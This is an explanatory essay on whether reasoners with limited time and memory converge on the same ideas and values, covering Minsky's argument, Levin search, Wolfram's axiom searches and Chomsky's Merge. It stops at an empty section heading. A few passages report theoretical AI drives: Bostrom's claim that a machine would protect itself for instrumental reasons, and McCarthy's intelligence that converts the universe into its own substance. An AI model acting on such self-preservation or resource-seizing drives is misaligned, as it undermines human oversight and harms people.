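# Would reasoners with limited time and memory arrive at the same simple ideas, and the same values?

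## The question and the ideas it needs

Suppose two reasoners have no common history. One belongs to a species that stores grain through a cold season, and the other is a machine that has to ration the metal it builds with. Both need to keep track of quantities, but they have little time and memory, so each starts with methods that use little of either and keeps one that works. Would they end up with the same method? If so, would they also be alike in ways beyond bookkeeping, such as what they want the grain or the metal for?

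Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, took up the first of these questions in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, an essay on whether people could talk to extraterrestrials. Minsky (1985) argued that they could, if the aliens wanted to, because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials, and those limits push minds toward the same ideas. He called his own arguments "very weak". The same question arises for any resource-limited reasoner, meaning a mind, a machine or an evolving population that must solve problems with limited time, memory and materials. Minsky was more guarded about values, and allowed that humans might be unable to sympathize with what very advanced beings care about.

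### Writing any method down

Comparing two strangers' methods requires a common form in which any method can be written. The usual choice is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Most computer scientists accept that some Turing machine can solve any problem that a step-by-step procedure can solve.

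The table below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, adds two numbers. It represents each number n as a row of n + 1 strokes, so that even zero has a stroke, with a single 0 between the two rows.

| State | Head reads 0 | Head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | leave 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
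| 3 | leave 0, move right, go to state 4 | leave 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts with 11011 on the tape and its head at the left end. In state 1 the head erases the leftmost stroke, which leaves 01011. In state 2 it passes over the next stroke and fills the gap, which gives 01111. This is one stroke too many, so in state 3 the head moves left until it reaches a 0, and in state 4 it erases one more stroke. The machine halts after eight steps with 00111 on the tape, where three strokes stand for 2. The table contains no reference to numbers, so the process is addition only when someone interprets the strokes as numbers.

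Turing's definition puts no limit on tape or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions a Turing machine can compute in principle would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. So the tables of instructions that a reasoner can find, and can run with its limited time and memory, matter more to it than the tables that exist.

### Searching from the short end

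Program length, the number of bits in a program or rule set, measures how simple the program's output is. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a string described as "32 repetitions of '01'". By contrast, a sequence of 64 coin flips will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. A simplicity prior uses the same measure to give hypotheses with shorter programs more starting probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

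There are far fewer short programs than long ones. With two symbols, and with every cell of the table free to hold any instruction (including "halt"), there are 64 possible one-state tables, 20,736 two-state tables, about 16.8 million three-state tables and 25.6 billion four-state tables, one of which is the adding machine above. A reasoner short of time could hardly get through the long tables if it started with them. The natural procedure is enumeration, which means listing all the programs (or other rule systems) of a given form, simplest first, and examining each.

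But some programs never halt, so a searcher can't wait for each one to finish. Leonid Levin published a way round this in 1973, which Chedid (2017) describes in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search starts with a small budget of t steps, runs each program of length l for at most t × 2^(−l) steps, and checks whether it has produced a correct solution. If none has, the search doubles t and starts again. When t is 16, a one-bit program gets eight steps, a two-bit program four, a three-bit program two and a four-bit program one, and longer programs don't run until a later round.

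Levin's method uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. In such a code the shares 2^(−l) add up to at most one, so a round with budget t takes at most t steps. Because the budget doubles each round, all the rounds together take fewer steps than twice the last budget. If the successful program has length l and needs t* steps, including checking, the search takes about 2^(l+1) × t* steps in total. This total doubles with each extra bit of length and with each doubling of the running time. For a program that needs 128 steps, the search takes at most roughly 262,000 steps if the program is ten bits long, but may take 268 million if it is twenty bits long.

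No animal or engineer searches in quite this way, and Chedid notes that the factor of 2^(l+1) limits the method's use in practice. It's an idealization of trying whatever takes the least effort first. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the same theory, proposed in 1985 that a searcher should store its old solutions and build new programs that refer to them, which can make the new programs much shorter. That is closer to how people work. It also makes agreement harder to expect, because two reasoners with different stored solutions will have short programs for different things. Program length alone therefore doesn't settle how far "simple" means the same thing for every reasoner.

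A reasoner might also look for axiom systems instead of procedures. An axiom system is a set of starting statements from which the theorems of a field of mathematics are derived. For the counting numbers, the standard example is the five axioms that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Natural Numbers and Induction* gives them in plain words: 1 is a number; every number has exactly one successor; numbers with the same successor are the same number; 1 is not the successor of any number; and every number can be reached from 1 by repeatedly taking successors. If S(a) is the successor of a, two rules define addition, a + 1 = S(a) and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Since 2 is S(1), it follows that 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(3) = 4. Richard Dedekind had proposed similar axioms in 1888, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Peano axioms*, but both men were European mathematicians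 working in the same decade, so the similarity is poor evidence that independent reasoners converge. Axiom systems of this kind are finite strings of symbols, so they can be enumerated just as programs can.

### What a reasoner wants

The grain-keeper might say that it counts sacks to know whether the store will last, and that this matters because its young would otherwise starve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a similar chain, from helping people in need, to satisfying their needs, to their pleasure, and argues that the chain has to end in something good for its own sake. That entry is about what is in fact good, but in the debate about resource-limited reasoners, the same kind of chain describes what an agent happens to want. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. A tool is a concept, method or subgoal that is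 useful for many different final values.

Even a count can be wanted for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial agent whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The finished count is the agent's final value, and arithmetic is a tool for reaching it. The same thing can also be both a final value and a tool. Humans seem to want survival partly for its own sake and partly for what it lets them do, and Bostrom argues that a machine that placed no final value on its survival would often still have reason to protect itself. So an observer who sees two agents defending themselves, or hoarding grain, learns little about what either one finally wants.

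Economists and philosophers represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds one from three holidays. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure the gaps between them, we offer the traveler a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveler likes the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. We could also set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would get 4. We can choose any zero point and unit, but the traveler's preferences determine the order of the holidays and the relative sizes of the gaps.

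A traveler with the opposite ranking would get an equally good utility function. The theory is about whether preferences are consistent, not which desires are appropriate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It gives an exact way to state that two agents rank the same outcomes alike, but no reason to expect that they will. Two agents who each want all the grain for themselves have the same form of desire but rank the outcomes in opposite ways. Similarly, if limits on time and memory gave every reasoner a wish for its own survival, that would be a kind of convergence, but the reasoners could still fight each other.

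### Three kinds of agreement and two sources of it

"They would think like us" can mean at least three things. Reasoners agree in predictions when they give the same answers to the same questions. They agree in concepts when the same internal structure produces those answers, and they agree in values when they rank outcomes the same way. People debating the question often shift between these meanings.

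Two addition machines show that reasoners could make the same predictions with different concepts. Alongside the four-state table, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints a six-state table that can add any quantity of numbers. Given 1 and 1, it also finishes with three strokes, though it takes 17 steps instead of eight. Anyone who tested the two machines only on pairs of numbers, and looked only at the answers, would think they were the same. Given three numbers, they produce different answers, because the four-state machine joins the first two and halts with the third untouched. Minsky raised the same worry about people, that two speakers might always agree on which things to call "green" but mean different things by the word. He thought this unlikely because one meaning would probably be far more complicated than the other, and both speakers would build the simpler one first.

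Bostrom illustrates the gap between concepts and values with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and his argument requires only that the man could be excellent at prediction and planning. The man might share every concept his neighbor has, including the days of the week. The thought experiment makes it conceivable that minds with the same concepts could have different values, but leaves open whether any process that builds minds under tight limits would often produce them.

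Strangers might agree for two different reasons. The first is that methods that produce errors fail and disappear. A grain-keeper whose method loses every sixth sack, for example, runs out of food. The second is that searchers who start with the shortest candidates find the same simple items early. Levin's procedure has a separate part for each reason. It checks every output to reject wrong answers, and its search order determines which right answer it finds first.

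Reasoners might agree because they correct their errors or because they search through ideas in the same order, and these explanations make different predictions. Where several methods pass every test, only the order of search could lead strangers to the same one. If agreement came only from correcting errors, it should be firm wherever mistakes do serious harm, however complicated the subject. If it came only from the order of search, it should extend even to matters that nothing ever tests, and should weaken as ideas grow long enough to have many rivals of about the same length. Minsky uses both explanations. He observes that arithmetic with two of its numbers made equal is useless for keeping track of real things, and that a search through simple processes soon finds ordinary arithmetic. He grants that agreement has to fail somewhere among complicated things.

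Values fit this scheme less easily. Checking the sacks can expose a wrong count, but a final value predicts nothing, so it's hard to see what observation could refute it. But some values make the agents who hold them less likely to survive and reproduce. A creature that did not mind starving would leave few descendants, so Bostrom expects an evolved alien to have motives that concern food, injury or offspring. He sees no such reason to expect them in an artificial mind. Whether reasoners arrive at the same values may therefore depend on whether they evolved or were designed.

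### The two disputes

The dispute about structures comes first because the dispute about values uses the same terms. Minsky's side holds that limits on time and memory lead minds to the same simple ideas because nothing else so simple can serve the same purpose. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer who has spent decades running very small programs to see what they do, represents the opposing view that there are many equally simple alternatives and the familiar ideas are a selection from them.

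One camp, which includes Bostrom and Armstrong, holds that reasoners converge on useful tools but can still differ in their final values. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The other camp holds that the pressure that selects concepts also selects values. Some in this camp appeal to which values survive among agents who must deal with one another. Others appeal to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which a good enough reasoner might discover and be moved by. Häggström (2018) examines moral realism as one of four challenges to Bostrom's framework in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

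## Minsky's argument that limits on time and memory lead minds to the same ideas

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language for messages to extraterrestrials. It begins with elementary mathematics and builds up to social matters, so it can work only if the recipients already have something like human arithmetic. Minsky thought they would have it, and he tried to explain why in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*.

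Minsky reasons that an animal that copes well with scarce space, time and materials must have some way to represent its situation and some processes for working on those representations. From this he draws an economics principle and a sparseness principle. The economics principle is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and ways to formulate and remember the procedures it uses to reach its goals. The sparseness principle, which applies to a search through possible ideas, is that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical.

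Minsky's argument requires that the shared ideas be useful and that they have few equally simple alternatives. If all minds needed some way to keep accounts, but many equally simple ways would work, minds that had never been in contact would probably settle on different ones. And if simple processes all led to the same few results, but those results were useless, minds would have no reason to keep them.

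Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, like those a species must solve to build spaceships, without defining it exactly. He thought its distinguishing feature was speed. He estimated that evolution spent a trillion bird-years discovering how to fly, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. So his argument doesn't cover corals, even though they build large reefs.

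### The search through small machines

The evidence for sparseness comes mainly from an experiment in which Minsky set out to explore all possible computers and their programs by enumerating Turing machines. He and his student Daniel Bobrow got through the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing. They repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky called these A-machines because this operation resembles a fragment of arithmetic.

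The essay prints no tables, but the following two-state machine fits the description.

| State | Head reads 0 | Head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move left, go to state 2 | leave 1, move right, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 1 | leave 1, move left, stay in state 2 |

On a blank tape this machine writes a stroke, writes another beside it, and then runs back and forth along the row, adding a stroke each time it reaches an end. The row has one stroke after one step, two after two steps, three after four, four after seven, and it grows forever. A machine with a single instruction, which writes 1 on every blank square and moves right without ever changing state, also produces a row that grows by one at each step. Neither machine can add two numbers, which the adding machine described earlier needed four states to do. So the only arithmetic an A-machine has is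 the step from each number to the next. Minsky regarded such machines as the seeds of our other ideas about arithmetic, and thought it inevitable that some would arise in any growing mind.

The search found no B-machines, which would count in a way similar but not identical to that of A-machines. Minsky took this to mean that even the simplest B-machine must be so much more complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first. He drew the space of machines as a widening triangle of X's, with A's scattered through it from near the top and a single B close to the bottom. The B's position is a guess, since the search ended before it reached one.

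Minsky and Bobrow never published the experiment as a paper, but Minsky mentioned it elsewhere. Wolfram (2016), in *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)*, quotes the last exercise in Minsky's 1967 textbook, where Minsky notes that he and Bobrow had worked through all the machines with two states and two symbols in 1961, "by a tedious reduction to thirty-odd cases (unpublishable)". Brady, in *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life*, reports that Minsky had already mentioned the work in a footnote to a 1962 paper. He stated there that no machine of this size could be universal, meaning able to imitate every other Turing machine. The two men therefore seem to have been asking how small a universal machine could be, and the lesson about minds came more than twenty years later.

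The surviving accounts differ. Wolfram says there were 4,096 machines, which is the number of two-state tables if none can contain "halt" (the 20,736 counted earlier includes tables that do). But Minsky remembered that some of his machines stopped. Wolfram also says that most of the machines were repetitive and a few produced nested patterns, in which the whole contains smaller copies of itself. A machine that counts in binary leaves a nested pattern, so perhaps these were Minsky's counters. But a binary counter doesn't lengthen its row each time it counts, as the stroke-writing machine does, because going from four to five only changes 100 to 101. The two machines do the same thing only if we compare the numbers they represent rather than the marks on their tapes.

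So the experiment supports only the claim that little happens among the very smallest machines, and that what does happen looks like counting. It can't show how common B-machines are among larger machines. Minsky told Wolfram that after all the effort he wasn't inclined to go further. In 1991 Wolfram searched the next size up, machines with two states and three symbols, and found that a few of the roughly three million behaved in very complex ways.

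### Why near misses should be rare

Minsky's thesis was that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". He believed this partly because of the experiment and partly because, as a schoolboy, he had spent days trying to invent altered number systems and failed. His explanation was that a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are few small sets of rules, so most vast sets of consequences have no small set of rules behind them. If we change one consequence of a simple system, we therefore shouldn't expect to find a slightly different simple system that produces the changed set of consequences.

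Short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rows of symbols. There are about 18 quintillion different rows of 64 binary symbols, but only 32,767 programs shorter than 15 bits. Even if each program produced a different row, together they would cover about one row in 560 trillion.

However, Minsky needed to show that simple things are far apart, and his explanation shows only that they are rare. It doesn't show that the neighbors of a simple row are out of reach. Take the row made of 32 repetitions of "01", and flip the 37th symbol. A program can produce the altered row by producing the regular one and then flipping that symbol. Six bits are enough to pick out one position among 64, and the instruction to flip it adds a fixed amount, so the altered row is only slightly more complicated than the original. The same would be true of a counting machine with one exception built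 into it.

Minsky's argument still holds as a claim about the order in which reasoners find ideas. In Leonid Levin's search method, each extra bit of program length doubles the time needed. If an exception adds twenty bits, a searcher who starts with the shortest programs will take about a million times as long to reach the altered counter as the plain one. That may be enough for Minsky's purpose, because two reasoners short of time would both find the plain counter and stop looking, even though the altered one isn't unthinkably complicated.

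Minsky could also have replied that a patched system would be no good for keeping track of real things. But then his argument would depend partly on usefulness, as he knew. He wrote that it is hard to say precisely why ideas form isolated islands, because whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want to use them for.

The claim about order also assumes that minds and species try simple possibilities first. Minsky thought they must, because any evolving system first examines combinations of the simple parts it has already selected, and anything else would be hopelessly inefficient. In his view, accidents would affect only the fine details, not the broad course. This is reasonable, but evolution modifies existing organisms, so what counts as simple might differ between two lineages, as it might between two searchers with different stored solutions.

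Human history offers a small test of Minsky's argument, and it shows that useful ideas that look simple in hindsight can go undiscovered for a very long time. Mendívil-Giró (2025), in *The Number Sense and the Language Instinct*, describes cultures that have no words for exact numbers above three or four and use a word like "many" instead. He also relates that positional notation with a zero, which makes written calculation far easier, came from India in about the sixth century, and that the Greeks and Egyptians did without it. Minsky said only that an evolving intelligence would find such ideas "eventually", however, and Mendívil-Giró points out that people whose languages lack large numbers can learn another language's numerals with relatively little instruction, so everyone probably has the capacity for exact counting. But being able to learn it from a neighbor is not enough to support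 Minsky's argument, because his aliens have to discover it themselves.

### Objects, causes and goals

Minsky applied the economics principle to much more than arithmetic. He argued that a mind needs the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage time.

Minsky argues that minds need the idea of objects because a scene has too many combinations of features to learn about each one separately. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 subsets, or about a quadrillion. An animal that treated every subset as something new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. It has to group features that reliably go together. A sack of grain keeps its shape, weight and smell when someone carries it across a barn, so remembering the sack is more useful than remembering the whole barn.

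Minsky argued that perceiving an entire scene at once, without splitting it up, has drawbacks. He was answering an imagined critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive this way. A memory that worked like a hologram would store no more information than other memories with the same resources, and it would make the relations between parts of a scene very hard to retrieve. Two such memories would match only if the two scenes were almost identical.

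This is a good argument that a learner must group features somehow, but a weaker one that two learners will form the same groups. An animal that relies on smell starts with different features and might group them differently. At a 2018 symposium about messages to extraterrestrials, Gonzalo Munévar of Lawrence Technological University argued that creatures with different senses and cognitive structures would not develop similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics, according to Universe Today's report *Language in the Cosmos I*.

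For Minsky, a cause is a feature that helps an agent predict which of its actions will bring something about. When many small influences add up, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and prediction becomes infeasible. He thought the only way to deal with these problems, the ones we call hard, is to describe the situation in parts, chosen so that an action's effects mostly stay within one part.

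Goals divide hard problems in a similar way. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, a theory of how to make progress toward a goal by replacing each difficult problem with easier ones. Minsky saw no way to prove that every intelligent alien must use this method. But he argued that no other idea of comparable power was known, and he found it hard to imagine an intelligence evolving without discovering something so simple and powerful.

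We should be careful with arguments of that form. John McCarthy, who had started MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory with Minsky, made one about board games in *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (1971). He couldn't imagine an effective general game player, "human, alien, or machine", that did without the alpha-beta method, in which a player who has found one good reply to an opponent's move doesn't examine the others. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in 2017, uses another kind of search. McCarthy was right that a strong player of these games would search, but wrong that it would need alpha-beta. The economics principle may turn out the same way. Its broad claims, that a mind must divide problems and predict the effects of its actions, are much safer than claims about how it must do so.

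Minsky also looked for the same machinery in human grammar. He suggested that nouns often stand for objects and verbs for differences or changes. We say "it soon will start to rain" because our minds require something to be responsible for any change, even when there is no actor. Clauses let us treat a whole description as a single part of another description, so the same brain machinery can work on its own results. He thought aliens would need this ability to have general intelligence. The details of his argument are less certain. According to Universe Today, the linguists Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels, who also spoke at the 2018 symposium, noted that some of their colleagues don't accept nouns and verbs as universal even among human languages.

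### The limits Minsky set

Minsky called his arguments very weak and expected agreement to fail for complicated things. He also assumed that the aliens wanted to cooperate. He warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple, because people find standing on two feet easy, but it might astonish some aliens.

Minsky's argument may also apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He doubted that we could sympathize with much more advanced beings, but he hoped we could still communicate with whatever parts of their minds kept track of space and time, which might serve as a kind of universal currency.

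Minsky's list of ideas that aliens would probably share includes utility, linear approximation and simple program-like procedures, all of which would help in arranging trade. He thought the list might extend to some basic biology and to ideas about objects, goals and memory. It doesn't include any particular thing to value for its own sake. Utility doesn't supply one, since travelers can use it equally well to compare holidays even if they rank them in opposite orders. The closest the essay comes to a shared value is Minsky's expectation that intelligent aliens would have self-awareness, "to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare". He doesn't say whether they would want their welfare for its own sake or because they need to survive to solve problems.

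McCarthy was more explicit. He thought the methods of intelligence are mostly the same whoever does the thinking, because the problems determine them, but that motivations can differ much more. One very intelligent organism might be like a dog, solving problems when hungry or thirsty and otherwise lying down. Another might want to find out as much as it could about the universe, and a third might want to convert as much of the universe as it could into its own substance. All three seemed possible and stable to him, though he found it harder to see which could have evolved.

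### From counting to grammar

The boldest use of Minsky's experiment comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had long held that infants are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that every human language obeys. He thought these principles were biologically necessary, not logically necessary, so a species with a different history could have different ones. In a 1983 interview quoted in Universe Today, he said that if a language broke these principles, humans could not learn it the way they learn English or Swahili. They would have to study it slowly, over generations, as scientists study physics. As late as 2000 he wrote that "Martian could be different".

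Watumull and Chomsky (2020) reversed this view in *Rethinking universality*. They now think a Martian language might not be so different from human language, partly because of Minsky's experiment. They propose that the shared core of language is Merge, an operation that takes two objects X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}, without changing or ordering them. Merge can also apply to its own results. In Mendívil-Giró's example, it joins "ate" to "carrots", then "Mary" to the result, and continues up to "John said that Mary ate carrots", which can itself become part of a longer sentence.

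Watumull and Chomsky say that the counting operation in Minsky's A-machines "reduces to a form of Merge". A search through the simplest computations soon finds counting, so they consider it "not implausible" that it will soon find something like Merge too. They also adopt Minsky's explanation that there are few small sets of rules, so nothing similar to Merge should lie close to it. Chomsky was more tentative in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Chomsky*, where he called it "conceivable" that arithmetic and the core of human language could provide a means of communicating with aliens.

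Chomsky linked Merge to counting in a 2008 paper, which Mendívil-Giró explains. If a language has only one word, "one", applying Merge to it gives [one [one]], which we can read as two. Applying Merge again gives three, and so on without end. This is Internal Merge, which reuses something already in the structure. In ordinary language, it accounts for questions like "What did John say that Mary ate?", where "what" appears at the front but we understand it as the thing eaten. External Merge joins separate items, such as "ate" and "carrots".

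This derivation shows, at most, that a mind with Merge can count. The argument about aliens depends on the reverse, that a searcher that has found counting is close to finding Merge. Minsky's machines could count, but the two-state machine above has only a row of strokes. It has no separate objects to combine, and it can't put one combination inside another. In a passage from 2020 that Mendívil-Giró quotes, Chomsky himself says that Internal Merge alone produces no expressions of thought and allows only a one-word vocabulary. External Merge makes a language possible, and nothing in the 1961 search resembled it.

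Even the step from Merge to counting is in dispute. Guerrero (2026), in *Merge Does Not Trigger a n + 1 Recursive Function*, argues that Merge builds structures, whereas counting goes from one value to the next. If Merge copies the word "one", the result is a repeated word, not a larger number. If it copies the concept of exactly one, and we take each copy to add one more, we have assumed counting rather than derived it. This objection is sound within its scope, but it also applies to the A-machines, whose strokes, like the adding machine's, are numbers only to someone who uses them that way.

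Merge also closely resembles another structure that does much the same job. LISP, the programming language McCarthy invented, builds its data from ordered pairs, in which (X, Y) differs from (Y, X). Programmers can nest these pairs without limit, as Merge nests sets. Watumull and Chomsky would call the pair less simple, because order is additional structure. But everything on a Turing machine's tape is already in some order, and the machine needs extra steps to ignore that order. So Merge doesn't look like an isolated structure, and which of the two is simpler depends on what the searcher starts with.

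The same difficulty affects the rules of grammar that are supposed to follow from Merge. In the sentence "Carefully, the guy who fixed the car packed his tools", listeners connect "carefully" with "packed", which is nearer in the structure of the sentence, although "fixed" is nearer in the string of words. Chomsky said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the nearest word is easy to compute, and that what people do looks more complex. The human rule is simplest for a mind that already stores sentences as nested sets. A species that stored them as strings would have reason to prefer the rule that picks the nearest word.

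Universe Today compares Merge to the camera eye, which octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately because the laws of optics allow only one good way to build an eye that meets their needs. Biologists think that eyes of various kinds evolved more than forty times, but Watumull and Chomsky themselves say that Merge appeared recently and only in humans. If Merge is so simple that any search soon finds it, it's surprising that no other lineage seems to have found it in the more than 600 million years since the ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates parted. Perhaps a brain needs a great deal else before Merge is useful to it.

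## Wolfram's opposing view, and what searches through small programs and axiom systems have found

Wolfram kept searching for decades after Minsky and Bobrow stopped. He came to think that human mathematics is a small selection from a great many possible kinds, and that only history explains the selection.

### Simple rules with complicated results

Wolfram began studying cellular automata in the early 1980s. A cellular automaton is a row of cells with a rule that sets each cell's next color from its current color and its neighbors' colors. Under the rule he numbers 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbor is black, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbor) is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and later rows soon become very irregular. In *Logic,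 Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, Wolfram recalls his surprise that some of the simplest possible rules could produce such irregular patterns.

Wolfram calls such behavior computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find the result is to run every step. He also proposed a Principle of Computational Equivalence. *On the necessity of complexity* (Joosten, 2018) gives a version in which almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are computations of the same, maximal sophistication. If that is right, rich systems are common enough that a searcher doesn't have to look far to find one.

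In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram applied the same idea to axiom systems. Mathematicians have worked with so few of them that he could print most of them on two pages. He looked for a general property that sets these few apart and found none. He argued that whatever general property they have, other systems have it too, including some quite simple ones. For instance, the axioms of logic determine a single operation, but so do many other sets of axioms. History also affects which theorems get attention within a field. When Wolfram listed the theorems of basic logic in order, he found that textbooks had named only a few.

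Wolfram denies that people kept the axiom systems they did because those systems describe the world or because they suit the human brain. He thinks the rules we find by searching through simple possibilities often capture natural systems better than traditional mathematics does.

Wolfram and Minsky, however, address slightly different questions. Wolfram looks for systems as rich as ours, while Minsky needs to know whether other systems could do the same job. A system might have as many theorems as arithmetic and still be useless for counting sacks of grain. Wolfram's examples from nature show that unfamiliar rules can be useful for modeling, but a reasoner who has to ration supplies needs to keep accounts before it models nature.

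Wolfram could also argue that most systems with complicated behavior can probably imitate any other, so nearly all of them contain arithmetic in an encoded form. But encoded arithmetic doesn't help a reasoner who is short of time and doesn't know the encoding. Wolfram concedes that mathematicians hardly ever use such encodings.

### The search for logic's axiom

Wolfram used ordinary logic for his best-known test of how special our mathematics is. We can express all of ordinary logic with one operation, NAND, which he writes as a dot. The statement p · q is false when p and q are both true, and true otherwise. So p · p means "not p", and (p · p) · (q · q) means "p or q". In 1913 Henry Sheffer gave three axioms for NAND. Carew Meredith had found a pair of axioms by 1949, and he shortened them in 1967.

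In January 2000 Wolfram used a computer to search for a single axiom by enumeration. Each candidate was an equation with an arrangement of NANDs on the left and one letter on the right. An arrangement of six NANDs has seven places for letters. There are 132 ways to bracket it and, with three letters to choose from, 3^7 = 2,187 ways to fill the places, which makes 288,684 candidates.

Proving that an equation yields all of logic is slow, so Wolfram first eliminated as many candidates as he could. An axiom only restricts what an operation can be. The equation p · q = q · p, for example, holds for both NAND and AND, so it isn't enough for logic. His program tried the possible operations on two values, then three, then four, and rejected every equation that allowed an operation logic doesn't allow. According to Wolfram, 296 candidates passed with up to three values and 100 with up to four. Removing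 trivial variants left 25, two of which turned out to be complete axioms for logic. No equation with five or fewer NANDs worked.

One of the two is ((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r. It's easy to check that NAND obeys it. Suppose p is false. Then p · q is true, so the first half, (p · q) · r, is "not r". The second half is true, because a NAND with a false input is always true. Combining "not r" with true gives r. The case where p is true is similar. It's harder to show that everything else in logic follows from the equation. A computer needed 125 steps to derive one of Sheffer's axioms from it, and 504 to derive another.

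Wolfram estimates that someone listing axiom systems from the simplest up would reach this one at perhaps the hundred-thousandth place. That is about right for equations of this form. About 34,000 of them have five NANDs or fewer, and his numbering puts the axiom about 54,000 places into those with six, so it comes at about the 88,000th place overall. He concludes that logic is more an invention than a discovery, since people had looked at so few simple systems that they could hardly have found it by searching.

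But the axiom's place in the list shows only how many systems come before it. Minsky's question is whether any of those could serve the same purpose as logic, and the search gives his view a little support. The first 4,000 places include a shorter equation, ((p · p) · q) · (q · p) = q. If statements can only be true or false, NAND and its mirror image NOR are the only operations that obey it. A reasoner who found this equation would already have the right operation, but could not derive all of logic's theorems from it, because an operation on three values obeys it too. So this simpler system is an incomplete version of logic rather than a rival to it. However, Wolfram was looking for logic, and his tests rejected every other system, regardless of what it might have been useful for.

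The figure of a hundred thousand also depends on which assumptions we start with. If we assume that p · q = q · p, 32 equivalent equations out of only 3,402 give logic. That is why Wolfram could also write, in 2002, that a list of the simplest few thousand systems would probably include logic.

### Observers with limits

Wolfram later moved some way toward Minsky's view. In *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, Wolfram (2021) asks whether aliens who arrive in a starship must have numbers. He first answers that nothing in the universe or in mathematics forces anyone to have them. Someone who lives in the jungle with a few dogs, each with its own name and character, may never think of them as a group to count. We can count things only if we already see them as separate, lasting and alike. In Wolfram's model of physics, the universe is a network that simple rules keep rewriting, and at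 the lowest level it contains no quantities.

But observers like us have too little computing power to follow the network step by step, so we have to pick out the parts that are regular enough to predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility. We also experience events one after another, and we treat ourselves and other things as lasting through time. Wolfram argues that such an observer will end up with some version of numbers. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he similarly claims that any observer with limited computing power who assumes that it persists through time must arrive at the core laws of physics that we know. He also allows that aliens who could visit us in a starship would have to see the world somewhat as we do, and that this might make numbers inevitable for them too.

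This is close to Minsky's economics principle, which also starts from scarce resources, but Wolfram and Minsky disagree about how much follows from that scarcity. Wolfram holds that a reasoner with limits must look for regularities, but that few regularities involve numbers in any important way. In the programs he has explored, the most common are repetition and nesting. To predict a nested pattern at step t, it often helps to write t in binary and combine the digits one at a time, without ordinary arithmetic.

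Wolfram also sees no reason why an AI system spread over many computers would need numbers. He compares trains that run every 15 minutes with a system that uses everyone's destinations to send out vehicles in whatever complicated pattern serves passengers best. Software agents might also arrange every purchase in an economy without list prices. People who wanted to understand these systems would describe them with numbers, but in his view the systems could work without them.

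The transport example isn't very convincing. If a vehicle has four seats, the system must stop assigning passengers to it after the fourth, so something in the system has to change with each passenger until the vehicle is full. This is counting in the same sense that Minsky's A-machines count, even if nothing in the program looks like a numeral. The system also has limited time and memory, so Minsky's argument should apply to it. Wolfram's point is stronger for large decisions that no short calculation can summarize, where a reasoner with more computing power might have less use for simple concepts.

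### What the smallest machines compute

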